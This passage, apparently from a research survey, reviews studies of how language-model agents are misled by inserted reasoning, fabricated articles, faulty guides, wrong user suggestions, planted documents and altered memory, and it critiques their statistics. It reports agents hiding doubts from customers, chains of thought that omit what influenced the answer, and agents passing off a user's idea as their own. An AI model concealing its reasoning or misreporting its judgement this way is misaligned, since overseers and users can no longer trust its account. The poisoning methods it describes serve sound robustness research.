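To test recognition, the researchers showed a model the question and the thought and asked, for example, whether the thought had solved that question or a different one. Most models did well on the first three kinds, and the large models were almost perfect on irrelevant thoughts. Incorrect thoughts were much harder to recognize. The models were worse at spotting a wrong solution than at solving the same problem from scratch.

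The recovery test put the thought at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of thought, by as much as 92% in relative terms. The irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the large models could identify them almost perfectly.

The researchers then read 60 answers that the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, gave after they inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued with the wrong subject. It stopped to reconsider in 29 of the failures, with phrases like "wait, let me check", but it checked details within the irrelevant problem and never noticed that it was solving the wrong one. Among the 30 successes, the model noticed the mix-up in 16, returned to the real question only in its final response in 9, and was right by luck in 5.

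Larger models were no better at handling short irrelevant thoughts. After these thoughts, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, although the largest was more accurate without them.

Reminders helped a little. An instruction to watch for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought raised accuracy by 15–34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but it still reached at most about half its normal level.

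The gap between recognising and recovering is large, but part of it comes from how the two tests work. In the recognition test, the researchers told the model exactly what to look for and wrote the opening words of its reasoning to keep it on that task. In the recovery test, nothing prompted the model to check for misleading information. Reasoning about a polynomial problem also very rarely begins with a thought about photosynthesis, so the models probably had little practice at recovering from one. And a full-length thought usually ends with a final answer, which leaves the model little to do except repeat it.

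Yang, Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders write into their models' reasoning. The results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. For an agent, the recovery test corresponds to a late stage of the problem, when the agent has already written "the lamp is on desk 2" as its own thought. The recognition result still suggests that asking a model specific questions about a note before it enters the agent's reasoning is an easy safeguard.

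### One fabricated article

In these tests, the researchers knew what was wrong with the reasoning because they had inserted the flaws themselves. Someone reading an ordinary chain of thought wants to know whether misleading information affected the answer and, if it did, whether the reasoning would show it.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this with a model of eight billion parameters trained to forecast events. It reads a question and some news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. For each of 489 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article, which the researchers added to the real ones. A Claude model then judged whether the reasoning cited it. Each question had three runs and counts as a mention if at least one of them cited the article:

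| | Forecast moved | Forecast held |
|---|---|---|
| Article mentioned | 81.2% (397 questions) | 14.7% (72) |
| Article not mentioned | 2.5% (12) | 1.6% (8) |

The last cell is 489 minus the other three. The article shifted the forecast on 409 questions, and the model left it out of its written reasoning on 12 of them (2.9%). The share is 3.8% when counting individual runs instead of questions. Sarfati and colleagues call the model strikingly transparent about being misled.

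Whether the model mentions the article is a poor guide to whether the article changed its forecast. The model rarely left the article out when its forecast moved, but it also mentioned it in 72 of the 80 cases where the forecast held. The forecast moved in 85% of the 469 questions with a mention, almost the same as the 84% across all 489 questions. The lack of a mention doesn't mean that the model ignored the article either, since the forecast moved in 12 of those 20 cases. What the model writes about the article, such as whether it accepts or rejects it, should be more informative.

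The 84% isn't a failure rate either, because a plausible news report should move a forecast somewhat if the reader has no reason to think it is fake, just as a note that is right seven times in ten should move an estimate of where a lamp is. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. The four-way table can't establish that because it records only whether a forecast moved, not whether it moved too far.

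### Influence that leaves no trace in the text

In a separate experiment, the researchers removed real articles, one at a time, from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts that differed by one article. They averaged three forecasts for each version and measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond the normal variation between runs of the same prompt. In 460 pairs, the forecast shifted by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation.

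This figure can't be compared directly with the 2.9% for fabricated articles, because it is a share of the article removals that had a large effect, while the 2.9% is a share of questions. The two also measure different things, since nobody would expect a model to mention an article it never received.

Some of the 107 may not involve hidden influence at all. Forecasts vary between runs, so an average of three can shift by five points even when the removed article didn't matter. Suppose single forecasts have a standard deviation of five points. The difference between two averages of three then has a standard deviation of

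$$5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

and it would exceed five points about 22% of the time by chance. In the experiment, 35% of all pairs did. The real variation between runs may be smaller or larger than in this example, but pairs that moved by luck are also the ones where the reasoning shouldn't be expected to change.

The measure of wording is also rough. It measures overlap in words and character sequences, so it could miss a single changed sentence that determined the forecast.

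Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe, a small classifier that here estimates from the model's internal activity whether the forecast will turn out right. In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. They take this as a sign of influence that the written reasoning conceals. The agreement shows that the internal activity carried information about the shift. But it doesn't prove that the missing article was responsible, because the model's confidence might vary by chance between runs and move both the forecast and the probe's estimate.

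A simpler experiment shows why the written reasoning might not mention something that influenced the answer. The researchers had a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without reasoning. On the main test set, this immediate answer matched the model's usual answer after reasoning for 67% of questions, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and it corrected wrong immediate answers 4% of the time. On many of these questions, a misleading article could have influenced the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

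On the counting questions, the models were almost always right when they answered with little or no reasoning. Opus 4's additional mistakes therefore arose while it was reasoning, and a reader can often find the point where it returned to the distractor. On forecasting questions, by contrast, the written reasoning may mostly justify an answer the model was already likely to give.

For the agent looking for a lamp, some sentences in its reasoning are much better evidence of the note's influence than others. If the agent writes that the note puts the lamp on desk 2 and goes straight there, the note probably influenced it, and the tester knows which step to change in a rerun. If the agent never mentions the note, or writes that the note looks unreliable, the note may still have influenced it. Only reruns with and without the note can show whether it did.

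## Wrong advice, faulty guides and false documents during a task

An agent that can act can also check what it reads. If it reads a false note that the lamp is on desk 2, it can go there, see no lamp and look elsewhere. Coding agents can check information in a similar way by running software tests. Wu and colleagues ordered two Gemini models to follow a misleading suggestion exactly while repairing real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the tasks, compared with 77–78% without a suggestion. The researchers attribute these successes to the agents' habit of running tests and correcting themselves.

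When an agent acts, an early mistake also affects everything that follows. An agent that turns left one street too soon sees different houses from then on, and the rest of its directions no longer match its surroundings. It may also have the information it needs to correct a mistake and not use it. In one of Fu and colleagues' cooking tasks, the agent's guide included an instruction to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The store had corn in stock, but the agent wrote that it wouldn't buy any because, according to the guide, the corn should come from the farm.

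### Four faults in a guide

The cooking task belongs to MIRAGE, a benchmark in which Fu and colleagues give agents guides with four kinds of fault:

- Incomplete: the guide leaves out a step or the location of an ingredient.
- Incorrect: it contains a false detail, such as a recipe that produces no weapon.
- Misaligned: it was right until the world changed, for example because snow covered the green trees that marked a turning.
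- Underspecified: it is too vague to follow directly, as in "get the necessary ingredients".

The agents navigate a village, cook dishes with ingredients from several places, or collect materials in a dungeon to make a weapon and defeat a boss. GPT-4.1-mini completed these shares of the tasks, with a dash where the researchers didn't test a combination:

| Guide | Navigation | Cooking | Dungeon game |
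|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85% | 98% | 70% |
| Incomplete | – | 96% | 48% |
| Incorrect | 72% | – | 12% |
| Misaligned | 65% | 91% | 42% |
| Underspecified | – | 94% | 52% |
| None | 30% | – | 16% |

Faulty cooking guides barely affected this model but hurt weaker ones. With misaligned guides, GPT-4o-mini fell from 68% to 43% and Llama-3-70B from 78% to 40%. All these models are now old, so the contrast between navigation and the game is more useful than the percentages.

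### Why one wrong guide helps and another doesn't

The program that corrupted the navigation guides only added or subtracted one from some of the distances or turns, so the errors were small. An agent that walks four tiles instead of three ends up close to the right place, and may find trees where the guide described a road. The faulty guides also included landmarks to help the agent recover, such as a house to the front right that marked where to turn.

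Those landmarks complicate the comparison with accurate guides. The 85% is an average over three styles of accurate guide. The agent always succeeded with exact tile counts, but only 68% of the time with wrong counts. It succeeded 64% of the time with accurate directions that named only the turns and 76% of the time with wrong turns, probably because the faulty version had landmarks and the accurate version did not. The 13-point gap in the table therefore understates the damage from wrong tile counts and doesn't show how much damage the wrong turns did.

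The game leaves less room for error. The agent needs a weapon that works against a particular boss, the materials are scattered over several levels, and its health allows for only minor mistakes. If one ingredient in a recipe is wrong, the agent can search the whole dungeon for materials and discover the error only when it tries to make the weapon, after it has left the right ingredients behind.

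The agent could have avoided this with a command that lists all the true recipes at any time. Whether a check like this is worthwhile depends on the probability r that the guide is right, the loss D from following a wrong guide and the cost c of checking. Checking pays when

$$(1-r) \times D > c$$

Following the wrong recipe lowered the success rate by 58 points, from 70% to 12%. Looking up the recipes takes one action. Even if only one recipe in 20 were wrong, skipping that check would lower the success rate by an average of 2.9 points (0.05 × 58). The 12% success rate suggests that GPT-4.1-mini rarely looked up the recipes, or did so too late.

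The wrong recipe removed the benefit of having a guide, but it wasn't clearly worse than having no guide. The standard errors on the 12% and the 16% are about 6 and 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The other four models did better with the wrong recipe than without a guide. Llama-3-70B, for example, won 22% of games with it and none without.

Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on websites, giving it guides made of steps recorded from people who had completed the tasks. On a discussion forum, it succeeded 87% of the time with all the steps, 37% with one step missing and 11% without a guide. Across four websites and five kinds of fault, it always scored higher with a faulty guide than with none, although some differences were within the noise. The researchers still conclude that degraded guidance "often does more harm than good", based on a separate forum experiment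 in which omitting half the steps sometimes left the agent worse off than having no guide.

### Second attempts and human players

A failed run should help an agent find the fault in its guide. Fu and colleagues tested this with Reflexion, allowing up to three attempts at each task. With incorrect guides, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 72% to 75% in navigation and stayed at 12% in the game. Three independent attempts with a 12% chance each would have produced at least one success 32% of the time:

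$$1 - 0.88^3 \approx 0.32$$

The attempts weren't independent, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and the agent faced the same dungeon each time. But the reflections were supposed to make the agent act differently, and evidently they rarely led it to replace the false recipe.

The five human participants completed 96% of the navigation tasks they tried with an accurate guide, 72% with an incorrect one and 44% with none. In the game, they won 61% of the time with an accurate guide, 44% with an incorrect recipe and 83% with an underspecified plan. Fu and colleagues suggest that people may benefit from imperfect guides because they pay closer attention.

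The human results are too sparse to support that. All the percentages for the game are multiples of one eighteenth, so there were probably about 18 attempts per condition. With so few, a rise from 61% to 83% could easily be luck. The comparison with the incorrect recipe is more convincing, because people won 44% of those games and the agent won 12%.

### A confident suggestion from the user

Bad advice can also come from the person who sets the task, who may be wrong about how to do it. In one version of this, which programmers call the XY problem, someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. For XYEval, which is named after this problem, Wu and colleagues added misleading suggestions to six benchmarks. These cover customer service, software bugs (two benchmarks), command-line jobs, research with tools, and expert exam questions. Outside customer service,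 the suggestions begin with "I think" but otherwise express no doubt.

The scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative drop, 46.7%, was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. The last two columns below follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Clean | With suggestion | Newly failed tasks | Newly solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
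| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 30 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 25 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 15 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% | 14 | 9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% | 17 | 2 |

The Gemini scores are out of 89 tasks. The Claude and GPT 5.5 scores are consistent with a total of 81 tasks, although the paper lists 89 for them too.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed 14 tasks that it had solved before and solved 9 that it had failed. Chance could easily produce that split, so the Terminal-Bench results alone don't show that the suggestions harmed Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 30 new failures and 2 new successes, and GPT 5.5 had 17 new failures and 2 new successes. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for either model's changes.

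Comparisons between different companies' models are less reliable, because on Terminal-Bench each Gemini model faced suggestions it had written itself and the other two models did not. On the two sets of software bugs, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions for every model. Claude's advantage disappears on one of these sets, SWE-bench Verified, where its relative drop was 16%, compared with 9–11% for the Gemini models, although Claude attempted only 200 of the 500 tasks. In customer service, where fixed rules chose the suggestions, Claude had the smallest drop, 11% compared with 23–37% for the others.

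The only score that rose was Gemini 3.7 Flash's on SWE-bench Pro, the harder set of bugs, from 61.5% to 63.0%. That is a difference of three tasks out of 200, which chance could explain, though Wu and colleagues think the suggestions may have encouraged the model to explore.

### Doubts the user never hears

The agents took about as many turns with misleading suggestions as without them, so they didn't fail simply because the advice used up their steps. A judge model found that agents in successful runs tended to disagree with the suggestion, while explicit agreement occurred almost entirely in failed runs, often near the start. This is only a correlation, since an agent with no good idea of its own may be more likely to accept the suggestion and also more likely to fail even without it.

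When agents followed the suggestion, the judge usually found no critical reasoning about it. The share of such cases ranged from 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89% for GPT 5.5. In 19% of Claude's cases, the model expressed doubt but complied anyway. One agent wrote that it had to follow the instruction "even if I have reservations".

Sometimes an agent treated the user's idea as its own. After a user blamed a function in a data-analysis library, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that its "gut feeling" pointed to the same function. Such claims more than doubled when Wu and colleagues added the suggestions. Someone reading the chain of thought could easily conclude that the agent had reached the idea independently.

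The customer-service tasks show both an agent's private reasoning and what it tells the user. In 92% of conversations on average, the Gemini agents recognised in their private reasoning that there was a problem with the request or that company policy ruled it out. But in 23–34% of those conversations, depending on the model, the agent didn't mention the problem to the customer. The 92% probably includes some ordinary disagreements, because customers in this benchmark also make requests that break company policy when nobody has planted a suggestion.

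The simulated customers normally accept an objection as soon as the agent raises it. In a harder version, a "pedantic" customer accepts it only after a full explanation. The reported percentages work out to only four or five more failures per model out of 278 conversations, though Wu and colleagues present the added difficulty as substantial. An instruction about how to handle insistent customers made a bigger difference, reducing the relative drop for airline customers from 52–53% to 16–29%.

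### When is it reasonable to follow the user?

Wu and colleagues argue that an agent that carries out a flawed suggestion has misunderstood the user, who really wants the result the suggestion was meant to achieve. This argument works well for software bugs. Someone who writes "I think the fault is in this file" wants working code and has made a claim that the agent can test. If the claim is wrong, editing the file anyway doesn't help the user.

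It works less well when the suggestion concerns something the user is entitled to decide. In one retail conversation, a customer asks to change the T-shirts in an order to purple. The customer then says that cancelling the order would solve the problem, asks the agent to cancel it, and confirms. The agent cancels the order and refunds $2,772.44, and the benchmark counts this as a failure because the original goal was to change the colour. The agent should have pointed out that cancelling wouldn't produce purple shirts. If the customer still wanted to cancel, refusing would be hard to defend.

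How an agent should treat a suggestion seems to depend mostly on whether it is a claim the agent can check or a choice that belongs to the user, and on how hard a mistake would be to undo. An agent can try a doubtful fix on a copy of the code with little risk, but it may not be able to reverse a cancelled order. It should also expect many suggestions to be useful. Of the 500 original bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 already included the user's own ideas about the cause or fix. XYEval adds only wrong suggestions, so an agent that dismissed everything its users proposed would do well on it.

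### One false summary among true records

An agent can at least recognise a user's suggestion as an opinion, but a false document can look like any other search result. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses misleading evidence to test research agents on 100 questions, which they can answer by combining business records. One question is which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can identify the supplier, Brindle Components, either from certificates and delivery logs or from payment and gate records.

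The misleading condition keeps all of these records and adds a short article that names another supplier. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek repeated the false answer in nearly all of its new errors. The size of the drop also depended on the software around the model, with GPT-5.4 losing 66 points in the standard agent framework but 48 in another.

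Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and find fewer of the records. But some had already retrieved records that contradicted the article and still gave its answer. *DRNOISE* calls this verification inertia, and includes a simple model of how a capable agent can fall into it. Suppose that refuting the article takes m searches, and that before each one the agent accepts the article and stops with probability s. The probability of a false answer is then

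$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is about 67%. In the clean condition the same agent never finds a ready-made answer, so it keeps searching and could solve every task. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent chooses to stop. These values are invented, and the model describes an idealised agent.

The false article is unusually tempting in this test because none of the true records states the answer directly. On the open web, a correct summary would often be available as well as a false one. The result is still relevant to agents with long histories, which may contain a short, wrong summary of a run alongside the detailed log that contradicts it.

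### False conclusions in research reports

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested agents that search the web and write long reports. The researchers invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research questions. They had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting these conclusions, then added the documents to the agents' search results without publishing anything online. A report had to endorse the false conclusion, not just mention or refute it, to count as adopting it.

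Across two agent frameworks with three models each, one misleading document raised the average adoption rate from 0% to 54.7%. The agents never reached the documents' conclusions on their own, so the documents almost certainly caused the rise. Adding more documents had little effect, with rates of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

Timing mattered much more. Adoption averaged 40.5% when agents received the misleading material before starting their research, 44.2% during the research, and 85.5% just before writing the report. Agents that received it just before writing had almost no chance to find contrary evidence, so the two lower figures better measure how well agents dealt with false documents while doing research.

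The agents gave some weight to the source. They adopted false conclusions 61.0% of the time when documents appeared to come from highly authoritative institutions and 46.2% when the institutions had little authority. The rates were 61.0% for documents written like academic papers and 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Trusting papers more than posts is sensible, but a false document can easily imitate the style of a paper. Google's Gemini Deep Research distinguished more sharply between institutions, adopting false conclusions 54% of the time for high authority and 8% for low. It also adopted them less often after one document (27%) than after three (54%).

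Five models with access to search had classified all of these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising a false document in isolation isn't enough. The models all agreed partly because Zhu and colleagues rewrote or discarded any document that even one of them accepted. The models also had a single claim to check, while the research agents had a whole report to write. But three of the five were the same models that ran the research agents, so those agents could have found evidence against the documents if they had checked them.

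### Evidence that is hard to refute

Checking does not help when false evidence contains nothing the model can disprove. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims based on news articles, each with fabricated evidence. GPT-4.1 drafted the evidence, and rounds of review and rewriting then removed details that conflicted with widely known facts. The models being tested rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe) and could not search for information.

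For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief rating was 1.94 without evidence, fell to 1.72 with the first draft of the evidence, and rose to 3.91 after three rounds of revision. A single piece of revised evidence produced most of the increase.

Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by 93.0% on average, but a percentage has little meaning here because it depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5's rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, an increase of about 102%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would go from 0.94 to 2.91, an increase of 210%. It is clearer to say that the rating rose by about two points out of a possible four.

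Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, so some increase is reasonable, as it was for the fabricated news articles in the forecasting test. How large it should be depends on how often such evidence is fabricated, which the models could not know.

Qwen-Turbo was more susceptible when it reasoned in writing before answering. It rated the subtlest claims at 4.05 with written reasoning and 3.36 without it, even though its ratings without evidence were almost the same either way. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they are given and favour a coherent story over their existing knowledge. The evidence also affected practical advice. In a test with 800 requests for advice, 29% of GPT-5's recommendations changed, in some cases from waiting for confirmation to acting immediately. Some would probably have changed anyway if the model had answered twice.

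### False content and dead ends

An environment can also waste an agent's time without convincing it of anything false. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou et al., 2026) tested agents with false search results and, separately, with references to nonexistent papers, which led them in circles. Agents that resisted the false content often still followed the fake references. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 gave wrong verdicts least often of five newer models (26%) but followed the fake references in 58% of its runs.

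Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding dead ends are independent abilities, but five models are too few to establish this. Among the newer models, the two that did best against false content, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.2, were also the two least likely to follow the fake references. Accepting false content and following dead ends do look like different failures, though, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

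The same experiments show how a weak agent can appear robust. Llama-3-70B followed the fake references in only 5.6% of its runs, fewer than any other model. But it both retrieved a paper and followed up a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it fell into the trap in 7 of those. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating an agent like this as untested.

They also found that neutral news-style text misled agents more often than formal academic text, while Zhu and colleagues found the reverse. Informal text was the least persuasive in both studies. The most persuasive style for a false document may therefore depend on the task.

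### How much warnings help

The simplest defence is to warn the agent that some of its information may be wrong. Wu and colleagues told agents that users sometimes suggest steps based on false beliefs, and asked them to evaluate every suggestion critically. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 36.0% to 55.1%, still short of the 67.4% it scored without misleading suggestions. Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered completely. On SWE-bench Verified, the warning barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, which was 68.8% without it and 68.6% with it.

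A more specific warning quoted the misleading suggestion and included an instruction to ignore it. Most scores returned close to their clean level, which is evidence that the suggestions had caused the drops. But on the expert exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 52.3%, well above its clean score of 46.8%. The specific warning does more than cancel the harm, because telling a model that a line of thought is wrong gives it a clue to the answer. It also can't be used in practice, because someone would already have to know which suggestion was false.

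For research reports, Zhu and colleagues tested a prompt that asked the agent to corroborate important claims and a second agent that checked the finished report. In one framework, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without these defences, depending on the model. The range was 37–57% with the prompt, 20–58% with the second agent and 15–62% with both. Intern-S1-Pro had the 62% rate, and did slightly worse with both defences than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

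Wan and colleagues had another model describe the intent behind each piece of evidence before the main model read it. This reduced belief in false claims by between 8% and 41% on average. They argue that intent is easy to detect, since GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this result doesn't show that the method can distinguish deception from ordinary argument. The descriptions would be of little use if they made models doubt true claims just as much.

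Fu and colleagues measured how a warning affects agents' success, including when the guide is right. They told agents what kind of fault to expect and showed them an example of recovery. In cooking tasks where stored ingredients had gone missing, success rose from 48% to 60%. In navigation tasks with wrong tile counts, it fell from 22% to 16%. When the cooking guide was accurate, success fell from 65% to 58% because some agents doubted correct instructions and made unnecessary detours.

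## Whether agents use the content of stored experience

An agent that does equally well with and without a false lesson may have read the lesson and rejected it, or it may never use lessons at all. In the second case, it will also fail to use correct lessons. In an example from *PAST-Bench* (2026), an agent has saved a rule that outside observers, such as Maya Ross, must not receive the original notes of a meeting. When a user later asks it to share a planning note with the people who should receive it, the agent opens the note and sends it to all four participants, including Ross, without consulting the rule. If the rule had been false, the same behaviour would have looked like a sound decision to reject it.

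Reading the agent's reasoning can help show whether it rejected information or never used it, but only if the tester records the difference. In the memory system that Lee and colleagues study, an agent can open past runs, and a model labels how these runs affected what the agent did next. The label "none" covers both rejected and unused information.

### Altering the experience to see whether behaviour changes

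Zhao, Wang and colleagues alter an agent's stored experience and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does, they say that the agent used the experience faithfully. They tested 13 models in nine environments, which cover household tasks, websites, mathematical puzzles and knowledge questions, with four memory systems:

- *ExpeL* supplies lessons and similar successful runs from a fixed store.
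- Dynamic Cheatsheet supplies short notes and earlier questions with their answers, and updates its notes after each task.
- ReasoningBank supplies only lessons.
- G-Memory lets several agents share past runs and lessons.

Agents depended much more on past runs than on lessons. These are results for G-Memory on 134 household tasks:

| Model | Alteration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Curated past runs replaced with unrelated ones | 78.4% → 47.8% |
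| Qwen3-235B | Runs that the agents had collected themselves emptied | 78.4% → 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with meaningless symbols | 78.4% → 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Steps shuffled in runs that the agents had collected | 75.4% → 47.0% |

Qwen completed 41 fewer tasks with the unrelated runs and one fewer with the meaningless symbols. Lessons also made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it answered 100 HotpotQA questions with *ExpeL*. It scored 53% with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones, a range that chance could easily produce.

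GPT-5.2's 28-point fall when the steps were shuffled shows that their order matters, not just their wording. But the agent may not have followed the logic of the original runs, since it could also have done worse by imitating the shuffled order.

Six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters were also less sensitive to changes in lessons than to changes in runs. The larger models completed more tasks, but the gap remained. Each model wrote its own lessons, and Zhao and colleagues argue that poor lessons can't be the whole explanation, since larger models should write better ones. However, larger models may also need lessons less.

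### Dependence is not the same as judgement

By this definition, an agent that loses 31 points when a tester replaces its past runs with unrelated ones is highly faithful. It may have copied steps from the unrelated runs, which would be a failure to ignore irrelevant information. Or it may have ignored those runs and scored lower because it no longer had the useful ones. To tell which happened, the tester needs to know how the agent scores with no past runs.

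The same comparison helps to interpret the results of an agent that doesn't react to altered lessons. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks without lessons and 60% with good ones. If it recognises that altered lessons are nonsense and ignores them, its score should return to 50%. If it still scores 60%, the good lessons probably didn't help through their content. If good lessons never helped, all the scores will be about 50%, whether the agent rejects bad lessons or ignores every lesson.

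Most of the *ExpeL* results fall into this last category, because removing the lessons made little difference. ReasoningBank provides a better test, since lessons are the only experience its agents receive. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, Gemini-2.5-Flash completed fewer tasks on all four WebArena websites. But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols barely reduced its success, and sometimes slightly increased it. Altering the content had similarly little effect on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini-3-Pro.

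An agent that rejected the meaningless symbols should have scored the same as it did without lessons, so good judgement doesn't easily explain these results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text, or its style, may be what helps. But each website has only 106 to 187 tasks, so chance could account for differences of a few points.

The altered lessons also differ from the misleading information an agent is likely to meet. In a printed example of a corrupted lesson, conspicuous "CORRUPTED" tags replace a few words, but most of the advice remains readable. An agent that overlooked the tags and followed the rest would be using the content sensibly. The irrelevant lessons include "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", which couldn't mislead an agent searching Wikipedia. None of these alterations resembles a plausible false note about a lamp, so insensitivity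 to them doesn't show that an agent would resist one. Nakayashiki's agents, for example, changed their choice of tool after reading certain lessons.

### When agents follow a lesson too closely

The average success rate can stay steady even when lessons change what the agent does on individual tasks. For ReasoningBank, percentages published by Zhao and colleagues imply that, of 584 web tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved at least 84 without lessons but failed them with lessons. About 30 of these failures came from drifting away from the user's goal, 26 from wrong assumptions about the website and 28 from jumping to a conclusion. Drifting caused a much larger share of such failures in Qwen3-32B, 62–79% depending on the website.

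Some of these tasks would also have failed in a second run without lessons. But in the printed examples, the agent sometimes cites a specific lesson as its reason for an action, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents ignore the content of lessons.

In one of these examples, a customer asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent recalls a lesson that advises against opening an order's details if the total is already visible. It reports $2,126.32, the total of an order from October 2022, and fails. Without lessons, the agent opens the details of a different order, reports $365.42 and passes. However, another printed example dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the answer marked as correct seems to be for the wrong year. A language model judged whether runs had succeeded, so similar mistakes may affect others of the 84 cases.

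### Three explanations for the weak effect of lessons

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which are often vague or unsuited to the task. One *ExpeL* lesson advises an agent to refine its search terms if it keeps finding the wrong person. A capable model would probably do this anyway, so the lesson adds little even if the agent reads it carefully.

Their second explanation is that models give more weight to nearby text than to stored experience. They estimated how much small changes in each part of the context would affect the output. In Qwen3 models, the lessons had little influence in any layer, past runs had a moderate influence, and the record of the current run dominated the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's last action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's first steps, most of its effect would already be in the record of the current run.

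The third explanation is that some tasks don't require experience, because the model already knows enough. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which combine facts from several documents, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with intact experience and 63–65% under each alteration to its runs or lessons. On MuSiQue, a similar set, it scored 48% with intact experience and 43–47% with altered experience. If the experience didn't help, altering it couldn't lower the score much. The gap in sensitivity between runs and lessons was also smaller on other knowledge tasks. On two sets of difficult science and engineering questions, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in either.

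Lessons may also matter only at particular steps. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group let agents request stored experience while reasoning. This worked better than supplying it once at the start or at every step. Removing the experience when agents asked for it lowered their performance, and supplying it at random points didn't bring comparable gains. Agents tended to ask when they were less certain about what to write next. A lesson with little effect on the average task could therefore still matter for a few difficult decisions.

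### Past runs from the wrong kind of task

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, include the comparison with no past runs that is needed to interpret the effect of unrelated ones. They divided household tasks into easy and hard types and tested agents on the hard ones. The mismatched runs came from easy types, so an agent that had to heat an object might receive a run about cleaning one. They tested Ministral 3-8B, a small open-weight model, in three versions. One had no extra training, one had practised on easy tasks, and one had practised on easy tasks with past runs in its context. These are the shares of hard tasks completed, averaged over three repetitions:

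| Past runs available | No extra training | Trained without past runs | Trained with past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| Mismatched | 8.7% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Matched | 44.3% | 68.3% | 91.8% |

The third version scored 50 points lower with mismatched runs than with matched ones, but still 11 points higher than with no runs. It had lost useful information, and there is no sign that the mismatched runs misled it overall. The same could be true of the 31-point drop in G-Memory.

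Runs from another kind of task can still show an agent how to phrase its actions or divide a job into steps. Two of these mismatched runs raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on the hard tasks from 23% to 54% without any extra training. Relevance also mattered more than whether the runs had succeeded. Matched household runs helped more than mismatched ones, even though only 62% of the matched runs had succeeded, compared with 97% of the mismatched ones.

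Mismatched runs can lower performance when more useful runs are also available. In another condition, the agents received their first attempts at the hard tasks, all of which had failed. The version trained with past runs completed 60.7% of the tasks on its second attempt, about twice as many as with no stored runs. When mismatched runs were also available, it completed only 41.0%. The system supplies just two runs at a time, so a mismatched run may have replaced a more useful one.

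In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the agents' own failures hurt their performance. The same version completed 47.9% of hard tasks when the store held only matched runs, but 29.7% when it also held the agent's own first attempts, nearly all of which had failed. The drop occurred even though the prompt labels runs as successful or unsuccessful.

### Explaining a failure and avoiding it

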